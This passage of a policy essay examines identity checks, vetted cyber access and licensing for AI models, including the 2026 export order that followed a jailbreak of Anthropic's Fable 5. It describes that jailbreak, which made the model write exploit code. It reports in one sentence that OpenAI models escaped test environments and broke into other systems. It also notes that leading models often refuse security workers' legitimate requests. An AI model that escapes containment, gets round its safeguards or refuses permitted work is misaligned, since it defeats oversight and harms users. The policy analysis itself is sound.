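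Law also limits a government less than it limits others, because the government makes and interprets it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that American agencies can lawfully buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Officials would once have struggled to read all these records, but a model can combine them into a profile of each person. The restriction on mass surveillance is thus a preventive rule that reduces monitoring, whereas the enforcement argument predicts that such rules increase it.

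The best objection is that an elected government, rather than Anthropic, should decide how to defend the country. A company that can forbid surveillance could later forbid something essential. This is a good reason for Congress to set the limits, but a weaker reason to make a company sell a service on any terms, especially when the government can buy from a competitor. That option also means Anthropic's refusal alone cannot prevent the surveillance.

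Enforcement is also difficult because an agency may use a model in ways that the provider cannot see or audit. Emre Kazim, who runs an AI governance company, made this point in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, surveillance and the next frontier of AI privacy* (2025) when discussing Anthropic's earlier refusal to allow some police surveillance. On a classified network, the provider may have to rely on the model's refusals and the wording of the contract.

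Somebody else would then have to do the checking, such as courts, legislators or official inspectors, who can demand access to secret records that a company should not see. OpenAI proposes to help democratic oversight bodies build the technical understanding they need to examine how public agencies use AI. Their checks would include reading prompts that analysts wrote as part of their official work, not citizens' private conversations. Thirty days might be far too short to keep such records, since abuses of surveillance powers may take years to come to light.

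## Know-your-customer rules: what an identity check reveals and what it leaves out

A provider cannot tell the hospital tester from the ransomware crew by reading their prompts, so it may try to find out who they are. Banks already have to do this with their customers. Researchers, officials and AI companies have applied the same idea to developers who rent computers to train models, and to people who use the finished models.

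A know-your-customer (KYC) rule can impose up to four duties: verifying identity, assessing purpose, watching activity and reporting suspicious customers to the authorities.

Suppose the provider checks the identities of both people who want to map the hospital's network. Both hand over genuine passports, and neither has a criminal record. The provider now knows their names but still doesn't know which of them has the hospital's permission.

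The names still let the provider refuse anyone on a sanctions list. It can also enforce a ban, which OpenAI failed to do when the Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account. If someone later attacks the hospital, the police can ask who requested a map of its network, as Mill wanted them to consult the poison register. But the provider can answer only if it has kept the requests as well as the names.

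The pressure to go further comes from the more ambitious aim of stopping a first-time offender before he acts. His name does not show that he is a risk, so the provider asks about his purpose. He can lie, so the provider monitors whether his activity fits his answer. If it does not, the provider can close his account, but he can move to a competitor, so the authorities will want a report. Each of these duties leads to the next only if the rule-maker refuses to accept that the existing checks will miss some offenders.

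### Checking who rents the chips

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which many developers rent from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make these companies verify the identity of anyone who rents enough computing power to train such a model. One aim was to close a gap in export controls. American companies could not sell their most advanced chips to China, but Chinese firms could rent the same chips over the internet.

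Egan and Heim would set the threshold as a total number of arithmetic operations, initially about the number used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. Cloud companies already count the hours each customer uses a chip, because they charge by the hour, and can convert those hours into operations. The companies would warn customers at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any customer who reached it without passing the checks.

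Few customers would come close to the threshold. Suppose it is 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about the usual estimate for training GPT-4, and a chip performs 400 trillion operations a second. Reaching the threshold would take about 14 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 58 days. A university laboratory that rents eight chips for a month uses 5,760 chip-hours, about 1/2,400 of the threshold. The tester and the ransomware crew rent no chips when they type prompts to a finished model, so the scheme would not affect them.

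It would not stop the crew either. Egan and Heim accept that some smaller models already raise concerns about chemical weapons or hacking, and that their scheme would miss these models. They reject a threshold low enough to cover every model because it would burden the industry and yield too much information to be useful.

The cloud company would have all four duties for customers above the threshold. It would record the names, home addresses and dates of birth of each customer's directors and owners, and ask in general terms what the customer was doing. It would look for changes in use, such as a switch from running a model to training one. It would also report customers who matched a high-risk profile to the government, for example because they were on a sanctions list, had unclear funding or had strong ties to a country of concern.

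All this could happen without anyone reading a customer's code or data. The company would look only at the number of chip-hours, the type of chip and how the chips were connected. A rule can therefore require a company to monitor activity without requiring it to read content. These measurements are weak evidence of purpose, though, because both training a model and running it for many users can take a great deal of computing power.

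Evasion could widen the monitoring. A customer could split one large training job among several accounts or cloud companies, keeping each part below the threshold. To catch this, the companies would have to compare their smaller customers too. Egan and Heim suggest a technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies identify the customers they share without revealing the others. This limits what each company learns, but the comparison still includes customers the threshold was meant to exclude.

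The threshold could also cover more developers over time without anyone lowering it. Egan and Heim expected the computing power used for training to keep doubling every six to twelve months. A developer who started at a thousandth of the threshold and doubled their computing power every year would reach it in ten years. Egan and Heim therefore want regular reviews, so that the threshold can rise as society gets better at managing the risks, or fall as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power.

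### The American cloud proposal

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have given cloud companies one narrow duty and one very broad one. The narrow duty was to report three things about foreign customers who trained large AI models: how much computing power the training would use, when it would start and finish, and whether the customer had suffered security breaches (Allison and Triolo, 2024, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*).

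The broad duty had no such threshold. According to *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cloud companies would have had to track every customer's identity and verify the identities of foreign customers. A company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so a rule aimed at foreigners would have covered Americans too. Even a bakery in Ohio that rented a small server for its website would have been in the records.

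The rule's aims help to explain this breadth. Allison and Triolo list three: to stop foreign hackers from using American servers, to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the chip controls, and to reduce wider risks from advanced AI. A threshold for large training runs suits the last two aims but could miss hackers, who may need only one ordinary server.

Cloud companies also lacked much of the information the department wanted them to report, such as a customer's history of breaches, and would have had to ask customers for it. The trade group i2Coalition, in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), asked the department to let companies rely on customers' own statements about their AI models. That would have spared the companies an investigation, but a customer who planned to misuse a model could have signed a false statement.

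Allison and Triolo expected industry complaints to change the rule's details but not to stop it. The Commerce Department hoped to finish the rule by the end of 2024, but it was still a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI reporting duty, but not the order behind the identity checks, which he had signed in January 2021.

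### Checking who uses a model

AI companies have introduced identity checks of their own. In 2025 OpenAI announced that organisations would have to verify their identity before using its latest models through its API. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that developers would have to show a government photo ID from a permitted country and prove that they belonged to the organisation.

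OpenAI verified the organisation, not each person who used its account. If the ransomware crew steals the hospital's API key, the crew's requests appear to come from a verified hospital. The analyst Avivah Litan pointed out this gap in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025). Because verification alone would miss some offenders, she argued that dealing with misuse would require profiling users, which means watching their activity.

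Anthropic has checked identities through Persona, a document verification company, since April 2026. OpenAI also uses Persona. An outside verifier can store passport images separately from conversations, so that a thief who breaks into one company does not get both. The separation is incomplete because the provider still has to know which account passed the check, and a court could order both companies to hand over their records.

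A company that avoids identity checks may have to monitor its users more. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT users were under 18 from signals such as the times of day when they were active. Adults wrongly classed as minors could prove their age with a selfie through Persona, an identity-verification company. Most adults could avoid showing a document only because OpenAI analysed everyone's behaviour.

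### Vetted access for security work

Security workers have a particular reason to accept identity checks. Many have found that leading models often refuse their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes sending other requests to a less capable model, and Anthropic also does this.

OpenAI's programme for these workers is Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of a product called Daybreak. It has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for work such as writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. Anthropic's Project Glasswing also provides a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, for cyber defence, as The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos* reports.

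The same request can get different answers in different tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a request for a program that unlocks a browser's stored cookies on a Mac without the usual password prompt. The specialised model in the Red tier wrote the program, but the general model refused, both with its ordinary safeguards and in the Blue tier.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must pass a government ID check, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September 2026 they have also had to log in with a physical security key. The key helps stop a criminal with a stolen password from taking over an approved account.

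Businesses face more questions. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says Persona verifies the business first, and OpenAI then decides whether it is suitable. OpenAI may ask about the applicant's security skills and the work it plans to do. The application form also requires businesses to be willing to supply more information after they get access. They may use Daybreak only on systems they own or have permission to test.

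OpenAI continues monitoring after it approves a customer. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes OpenAI's list of controls, which includes identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations. Customers who want OpenAI to store none of their data must arrange that separately.

The checks get stricter as the models get more powerful. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers. Its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, its maker, rated high severity, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI added identity requirements, increased monitoring, and had the model check in with the company more often during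 high-risk work.

Daybreak checks identity first, then purpose and activity, as one would expect from the enforcement argument. But some of the monitoring covers the model rather than the customer. OpenAI's earlier models had escaped from test environments that summer and broken into other systems, which checking customers' identities would not have prevented. The programme also applies only to people who apply for it. Everyone else keeps the standard safeguards and does not have to explain their work to OpenAI.

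Mistakes can harm applicants. In August 2026 OpenAI told them that it offered no retries or appeals if verification failed, and that its support staff could not overrule a result or give more detail about the reason. It also admitted that it had removed some individual users' access while correcting its own technical error, and that they would have to reapply with no guarantee of success. Ashworth and Zedner would want a state to let people challenge such a decision, but a company does not have to, and a tester who depends on the model for her living may have no other remedy.

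The hospital tester might not qualify for the tier she needs. If she works for the hospital's own security team, the hospital can apply for Red. If she is a freelancer, she can normally apply only for Blue. If her employer sells security tests to hospitals, OpenAI directs it to a separate partner programme, because ordinary Daybreak customers may not use the product in services for others. The ransomware crew can avoid these rules by using an open-weight model. The Vanguard USA reports that some researchers think Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against such attackers.

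### Checking the user only for certain answers

Daybreak approves a customer for a whole field of work. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes checking users only when they want particular kinds of answer. The main example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, but so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. The scheme would work like this:

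1. Experts sort the sensitive knowledge in a field into categories according to risk.
2. The provider decides what a user must prove to get answers in each category. In biology, basic knowledge might be open to everyone, gene-editing protocols might require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate.
3. When the model starts to answer a question, the system works out which category the answer belongs to.
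4. If the category is restricted, the system looks up whether the user has the necessary proof.
5. A user with the proof gets the answer. Anyone else gets a refusal that explains what proof is missing. If the system is unsure of the category, it may let the model answer but keep a more detailed log.

Under the scheme, a person who splits a forbidden question into several innocent-looking ones would find it harder to get dangerous instructions, because the smaller questions might also require proof. The scheme could also help honest users, since some would gain answers and nobody would lose any if a provider asked for proof only where it would otherwise have refused. But a provider that can ask for proof has less reason to answer borderline questions without it.

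Wybitul estimates that requiring proof for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of requests. At 100 million requests a day, that would be 850,000, many of them presumably from students or from parents whose children have the flu. A narrower category would affect fewer people but miss more of the dangerous questions.

Nobody has yet tested the whole scheme. Ordinary classifiers could sort the answers, but an attacker may be able to fool them. Wybitul also suggests training the model to keep each kind of restricted knowledge in a separate module. An attacker who prevented the module from switching on would avoid detection but would also lose the knowledge. This idea is still entirely theoretical.

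Most users would never have to show identification, but a program would still examine everyone's answers to decide when to ask for it. Wybitul acknowledges a risk of surveillance for people who do show it, because the system links their real identities to their requests. The paper recommends logging use with a tool like Clio. That could remove names from the provider's statistics, but the system would still have to link each account to the kind of answer it requested.

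A biosafety certificate doesn't prove good intentions either. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He would have had little trouble passing a check of professional credentials.

### The Cato Institute's eight premises

In November 2026 the Cato Institute listed eight premises behind know-your-customer rules and argued that these premises do not hold for AI.

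1. Americans are generally free to trade and to decide what records to keep. The Cato Institute does not dispute this. A supporter can accept it too, since it only means that a KYC rule needs a justification.

2. Some kinds of transaction carry a higher risk of crime. The Cato Institute doubts that anyone could separate these from routine security work, and adds that companies may give up such work to avoid scrutiny. However, a rule can use the model's capabilities as its boundary instead of the customer's line of business. Daybreak leaves ordinary code review to the standard models and requires approval for those that write exploits.

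3. Other ways of reducing the risk are unavailable or inadequate. The Cato Institute would first try heavier penalties, better-funded investigators and stronger security. Stronger security is worth having in any case, but heavier penalties do little against criminals whom the police cannot reach, which was Shavell's reason for doubting liability. Testing each alternative properly could also take years, and a dangerous model might be on sale throughout.

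4. Knowing more about customers leads to timely enforcement. Against this, the Cato Institute points to American banks, which file millions of reports that lead to few investigations. A supporter can say that an identity check also works by deterring or excluding criminals, which produces no investigation to count. This is a fair reply, but it makes the benefit hard to measure, and a supporter who relies on it should offer some other evidence that the checks work.

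5. It is possible to detect precisely who is engaging in the risky transactions. The Cato Institute expects honest firms to describe their work truthfully and criminals to invent a good story, so that KYC would "filter for candor, more so than criminality". That is a strong objection to questionnaires. It is weaker against documents, because inventing a hospital with a registration number, an owner and a history is harder than typing "I work for a hospital". A patient crew could still do it, or buy a real company.

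6. The seller will not collect unnecessary information or misuse what it collects. In the Cato Institute's view, detailed records would show attackers which companies were testing which systems and where the weaknesses were. Researchers who feared that the government might read the records would also stop asking questions. A rule can reduce these dangers by requiring early deletion or letting customers keep the records themselves. A bare identity check avoids most of them, because it does not record what anyone is working on.

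7. Detecting an illegal transaction leads to enforcement. The Cato Institute doubts this when the criminals are abroad and American agencies lack staff. It thinks the agencies might pursue small startups instead, because these are easier cases. But a provider needs no court order or foreign police force to close an account, so it can interrupt a crime even when nobody can arrest the criminal.

8. Enforcement serves the public. The Cato Institute fears that the cost would protect large AI companies from smaller competitors, and that providers would become unofficial agents of the state. A high threshold would spare small companies, as Egan and Heim intended. A supporter could also leave out the duty to report suspicion, which does most to turn providers into agents of the state. That would mean accepting that someone banned by one company could try again at another.

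The Cato Institute makes identity checks easier to argue against by requiring precise detection. A check that stops a third of attackers may be worthwhile if it covers few people and burdens them little. The institute's arguments are much stronger against a duty that applies to every customer, because that would burden millions of people who were never likely to attack anyone.

This explains why the Cato Institute accepts KYC for early access by a few partners. A company with 50 partners can look closely at each one. The partners have chosen to apply and have something to gain from answering questions, and nobody outside the group has to prove anything. The company can also stop the extra checks when it releases the model to everyone.

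### Proving a fact without giving a name

An identity check often reveals more than the provider needs. A bartender only needs to know that a customer is old enough to drink, but a passport also shows her name and place of birth. Cryptographers have developed credentials that prove a single fact, such as an age or a qualification, without revealing the holder's identity.

One method is the blind signature, which David Chaum described in the early 1980s. He compared it to putting a piece of paper in an envelope lined with carbon paper. An official signs the outside, and the carbon copies the signature onto the paper without the official seeing the paper.

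Suppose a professional body wants to certify that the hospital tester is a qualified security worker. It publishes the numbers 33 and 3, and keeps the number 7 secret. Everyone divides their results by 33 and keeps only the remainder. The body chose these numbers so that raising a number to the power of 7, then raising the result to the power of 3, gives back the original number.

1. The tester picks a random serial number, 31, and a random disguise, 2. She multiplies 31 by 2³ to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17.
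2. She shows the professional body her qualifications and asks it to sign 17. It raises 17 to its secret power of 7, which leaves 8.
3. She removes the disguise by dividing 8 by 2. The result, 4, is the body's signature on 31.
4. She gives 31 and 4 to the AI provider. The provider works out 4³, which is 64 and leaves 31, so it knows that the signature is genuine.

The professional body saw only 17 and 8, and the provider saw only 31 and 4. Even if they compared records, they could not tell which member held the credential. Anyone could break this example by trial and error, so real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits.

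Such a credential can also help the provider enforce bans without learning users' names. If the professional body signs only one serial number for each member, and the provider allows only one account per number, a banned user cannot open a new account.

But the police cannot trace her through the credential either. If she attacks the hospital, the provider can tell them only that a qualified person did it, unless her payment details or conversations identify her. Mill's register deterred poisoners because it recorded their names. Some credentials let a court uncover the holder's name, but a government that controlled the court could identify any holder.

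A credential also does not prove that the person using it is the person who earned it, since someone else may have borrowed or stolen it. And it does not show what the user intends to do. A tester with a genuine qualification can go to work for a ransomware crew.

For the request to map the network, the most useful fact is whether the hospital has agreed, more than the user's name or qualifications. The hospital could sign a credential that allows its holder to test certain network addresses until the end of the month. The provider could check the signature without asking who the user was. The ransomware crew could not get this credential unless it stole the hospital's signing key or tricked someone there into signing.

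## Licensing: permission for developers and permission for users

With identity checks, the provider still decides whom to serve, whereas licensing gives some or all of that decision to a government. How much surveillance licensing requires depends mainly on who needs permission.

If developers need a licence to release a model, officials examine a few companies. If ten companies each release four powerful models a year, officials can test all 40 without learning any user's name. If people need a licence to use a model, officials have to decide which members of the public may use it. Reviewing 200 million applications at five minutes each would keep about 8,300 officials busy for a year, and the government would end up with a register of the model's users.

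### How a developer's licence can reach users

The difference between licensing developers and licensing users is clear until the government attaches conditions to the developer's licence. An inspector can check a pub's opening hours from the street, but San Francisco's bathhouses could reopen only if they watched their customers. A licence to release an AI model could likewise include conditions that can be checked without monitoring users, or conditions that require the developer to monitor them.

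| Condition of the licence | What somebody has to observe |
|---|---|
| Protect the model's parameters from theft | The developer's computers and staff |
| Make the model refuse to explain how to produce nerve gas | The model's answers to officials' test questions |
| Sell only to approved customers | Every customer's identity |
| Detect misuse and report it | Every customer's requests |

Officials can enforce the licence conditions on theft and refusals without observing users. But a developer that must sell only to approved customers, or report misuse, has to check people or scan what they type to keep its licence.

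Regulators have a reason to want these more intrusive conditions, because a model's useful skills are often the dangerous ones. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. The company offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block many requests about hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. (Mythos 5 is not the Mythos Preview that Anthropic had given to partners in April.)

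Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so officials who tested that model would find the same hacking skills behind both products. Programs that scan users' requests make Fable 5 safer, while Anthropic makes Mythos 5 safer by choosing who can use it. Officials who licensed either product would therefore also be approving a way of monitoring or selecting its users.

### The order of 12 June

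Three days after the release, the US government imposed a licence requirement on both products. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that the company needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to a lawsuit described in TechRadar's *'Way out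 of line'*.

Lutnick addressed the order to one developer, but the restriction depended on users' nationality. Anthropic could keep serving Americans only if it knew which users were foreign, and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the export rules' definition of a foreign national leaves out lawful residents of the United States. A Frenchwoman who is a lawful resident of Ohio could have kept her access while her sister in Lyon lost it, even though both have French passports. Anthropic might therefore have had to check every user's immigration status as well as their passport.

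An estimate based on users' internet addresses would have been faster but less accurate. If a model had 100 million users, the order barred 80 million of them, and the estimate was right 99% of the time, the company would still serve 800,000 barred people and lock out 200,000 whom the order did not restrict. Anthropic faced possible criminal penalties, so it shut down both models for everyone.

On 12 June, Americans lost access under a rule aimed at foreigners because the company could not tell them apart. The rule led to no extra monitoring, although under the enforcement argument such a rule should increase it. A cautious company may turn a rule into a total ban when nobody can sort users as the rule requires.

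In the longer term, companies have a reason to learn how to sort their users by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality. Under another such order, a company with these controls would lose only its foreign users. But it would have to check its American users too. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which appears to have been abandoned, would have required the same of cloud companies.

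Some lawyers thought that Anthropic had already started. The law firm HSF Kramer noted that the company's updated privacy policy allowed it to collect data on citizenship and nationality, "presumably" to comply with the order. The evidence for this link is weak. PPC Land's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* dates the policy to 8 June, four days before the order. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* dates the rules on identity checks to 17 June, so the dates alone do not show whether the order prompted the changes. But the same article quotes a company spokesperson who said that the checks were unrelated to the order and applied to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged.

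Anthropic's summary, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, mentions confirming a user's age or identity but not nationality. It also covers only consumer accounts, while the order applied to business customers too. But a passport shown to prove identity also shows nationality. If another order came, Anthropic could use the same documents to decide whom to cut off.

### A list of approved organisations

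The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 members, including large companies and government agencies. The permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

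This list required much less monitoring than the original order. Anthropic only had to know whether a customer was on it, and an approved bank did not have to ask which of its engineers were foreign. But everyone else remained without Mythos 5, including American organisations that the order had never been meant to restrict. Officials do not need to monitor people they have excluded, so a shorter list requires less monitoring.

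Fatimah (2026) reports in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that Anthropic described the approved organisations as ones that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". The hospital tester might get access if she worked for one of them, but a freelancer with the same skills would have no way to get it.

On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had worked closely with the government to train a new classifier. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly when it identified significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse.

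A report about a pattern need not name anyone, and Anthropic did not announce that it would hand over users' names. Axios found it unclear exactly how the company had met the government's concerns, so the classifier may not have been a formal condition for lifting the controls. But the government's objection to a release did end with Anthropic scanning what every Fable user typed more strictly. An objection like this can lead a developer to monitor its users more closely, even if users never need a licence.

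### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's order relied on export laws. The Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export, and it has often done so for computer chips. Under the rule on "deemed exports", showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

If answering a prompt also counts as an export, the government can require a licence whenever a foreigner uses a controlled model. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic’s Mythos but major questions remain* says this could apply even when the model and the user are both in the United States. Export law would then work as a licensing system for users. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented.

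Harvard Law Review doubts that it is lawful. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and a Fable user sees only the answers to her questions, never the model's parameters, design or source code. The department has previously treated cloud computing, which works similarly, as a service outside these rules.

The government could reply that a model's answers can reveal the technology behind it. In distillation, a company asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that foreign laboratories do this. The law review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rule on deemed exports expressly excludes that version. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer probably does not count as a release just because it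 could be used for distillation.

No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to set the order aside. According to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, the order had cut off members of Legion's development team in Canada, and the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion withdrew its claims in early July, after the government had rescinded the order. No ruling therefore prevents the Commerce Department from sending another such letter.

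### Reviewing models before release

Other designs focus on developers. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), issued ten days before the Fable order, President Trump told officials to create classified tests of AI models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency decides how skilled a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials examine the model, and its future customers do not have to provide any information.

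Trump also specified that this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. But that limit applied only to this part and left older export laws unchanged. Ten days later, Lutnick used those laws to require a licence. HSF Kramer therefore questions how voluntary the review is, since a company that declines may fear sudden export controls. Anthropic had taken part by letting the government test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but this did not protect it from export controls.

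Users become relevant again when the government and the developer together choose which trusted partners get a covered model early. Trump also told officials to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The hospital tester's employer is the kind of organisation he meant. A government choosing partners has to look only at those it is considering, but it also decides who must wait.

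Officials can get a company to limit a release without a formal order. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations. OpenAI did so on 26 June, the day Lutnick approved the list for Mythos 5. Axios reports that OpenAI called the government's reviews unsustainable. An informal request like this requires very little monitoring, since officials only have to approve some names. An excluded customer also has little to challenge, because there may be no published decision.

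Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed a compulsory system in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. A developer could not release such a model without taking part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy, and would have to hand over the model's code, parameters and training data on request. A developer that released a model in breach of these duties would be fined at least $1 million a day. A year after its introduction, the bill had not become law.

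The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let officials examine a few companies in great detail while learning almost nothing about the public. However, training data may contain things people wrote, including private things, and officials could see these if they asked for the data. The bill could also affect users more directly if the tests showed that a model was safe only with close monitoring.

### Why supporters want licences

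Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the classic case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that models can develop dangerous abilities unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is available, and that such abilities then spread. They did not expect companies to solve these problems by regulating themselves, and proposed safety standards, a duty to report to the government and ways to enforce compliance, which could include licences to release the most capable models.

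Shavell's reasons for doubting lawsuits apply to AI developers too, since they may be unable to pay for the harm they cause or may escape suit. Testing 40 models a year also costs little compared with a billion-dollar disaster, and inspectors can easily find the companies that train them.

Licensing developers might reduce surveillance. If tests show that a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, nobody needs to search its users' conversations for attempts to make one. This works only where the model lacks the dangerous skill. Security testers and attackers use the same skill to find flaws in a hospital's software, so removing it from the model would also take it away from the testers. The licensing authority would probably approve such a model with safeguards and rely on monitoring.

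Some developers now want a form of licensing. On the evening it shut down both models, Anthropic repeated in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted them to do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic was in a dispute with its regulator and had an obvious interest in more procedure, but it had little to gain from conceding that the government should have the power to block releases at all.

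### Whether licences protect large companies

The Cato Institute feared that know-your-customer rules would protect large AI companies from smaller competitors, and the same worry applies to licences. If a review cost a developer $5 million in staff time and testing, that would be 0.01% of yearly revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 25% for a start-up with $20 million. During a 30-day review, a start-up that spends $3 million a month and has nothing else to sell would also lose about $3 million, while a large company could keep selling its older models.

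A threshold like the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would greatly weaken this objection, because a company that can pay for 10²⁶ operations can probably pay for a review. The objection would be stronger if the government later lowered the threshold, or if small companies with efficient methods built models as dangerous as those of large companies.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argues that giving the US government early access can help a developer win government contracts and keep competitors out. The benefits of becoming a trusted partner may outweigh the burden of review, so companies may agree to demands they would otherwise resist. Without a common standard, each company has to negotiate alone.

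The Fable order shows that a licence can also hurt a leading company. Anthropic lost its two newest products for more than two weeks while its competitors kept selling theirs. The worry about incumbents still holds, because officials who can decide case by case can either favour a large company or single one out.

### Secret criteria

Much of RUSI's criticism concerns how the government sets the limits. The executive order's threshold for a covered model is classified, so outsiders cannot know what a model must be able to do before the government asks for it. RUSI does not object to governments examining models, and it points to the European Union's AI Act, which gives officials published powers to demand information from developers and evaluate their models. It criticizes the American order for giving officials access before anyone else, on criteria the public cannot read. It asks who sets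 the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what people who are denied access can do about it.

A government has reasons to keep some of the test secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a detailed test of hacking skills might help criminals. But these reasons apply more to the questions than to the standard. Learner drivers know what they must be able to do and how many mistakes they may make, but not which route the examiner will choose. A government could likewise publish the kind of attack that makes a model "covered" and keep the test secret.

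Without a published standard, nobody can tell whether officials are holding every company to the same one. Anthropic raised this problem on 12 June, when it argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because every model has such weaknesses. That argument is close to Spooner's demand for consistency.

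Anthropic later supported its claim with tests. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code for the flaw as Fable 5 had. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic ran these tests on its own behalf, and the administration gave a different account, saying the company had failed to take Amazon's warning seriously.

One answer to the demand for consistency is to measure how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, just as a law might treat correcting a ransom note differently from writing the ransomware. Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. The technique in the Amazon report would score low on the first measure if other models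 could do the same. A licensing authority could publish a similar scale and suspend a model only when a jailbreak scores above a stated threshold.

Anthropic began drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Companies that may face suspension know the subject well, but they also have a reason to set the limit too high. Outside researchers could check their choices if the scale and the scores were public.

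### Who can appeal

Anthropic had almost no chance to object before the 12 June order took effect. The letter contained no specific details of the government's concern, and the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. A month later, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Another agency's review might have been useful, since the dispute depended on a technical question about what other models could do.

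Even after Mythos 5 partially returned, its users had little assurance of keeping access, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". The executive order on voluntary review likewise creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

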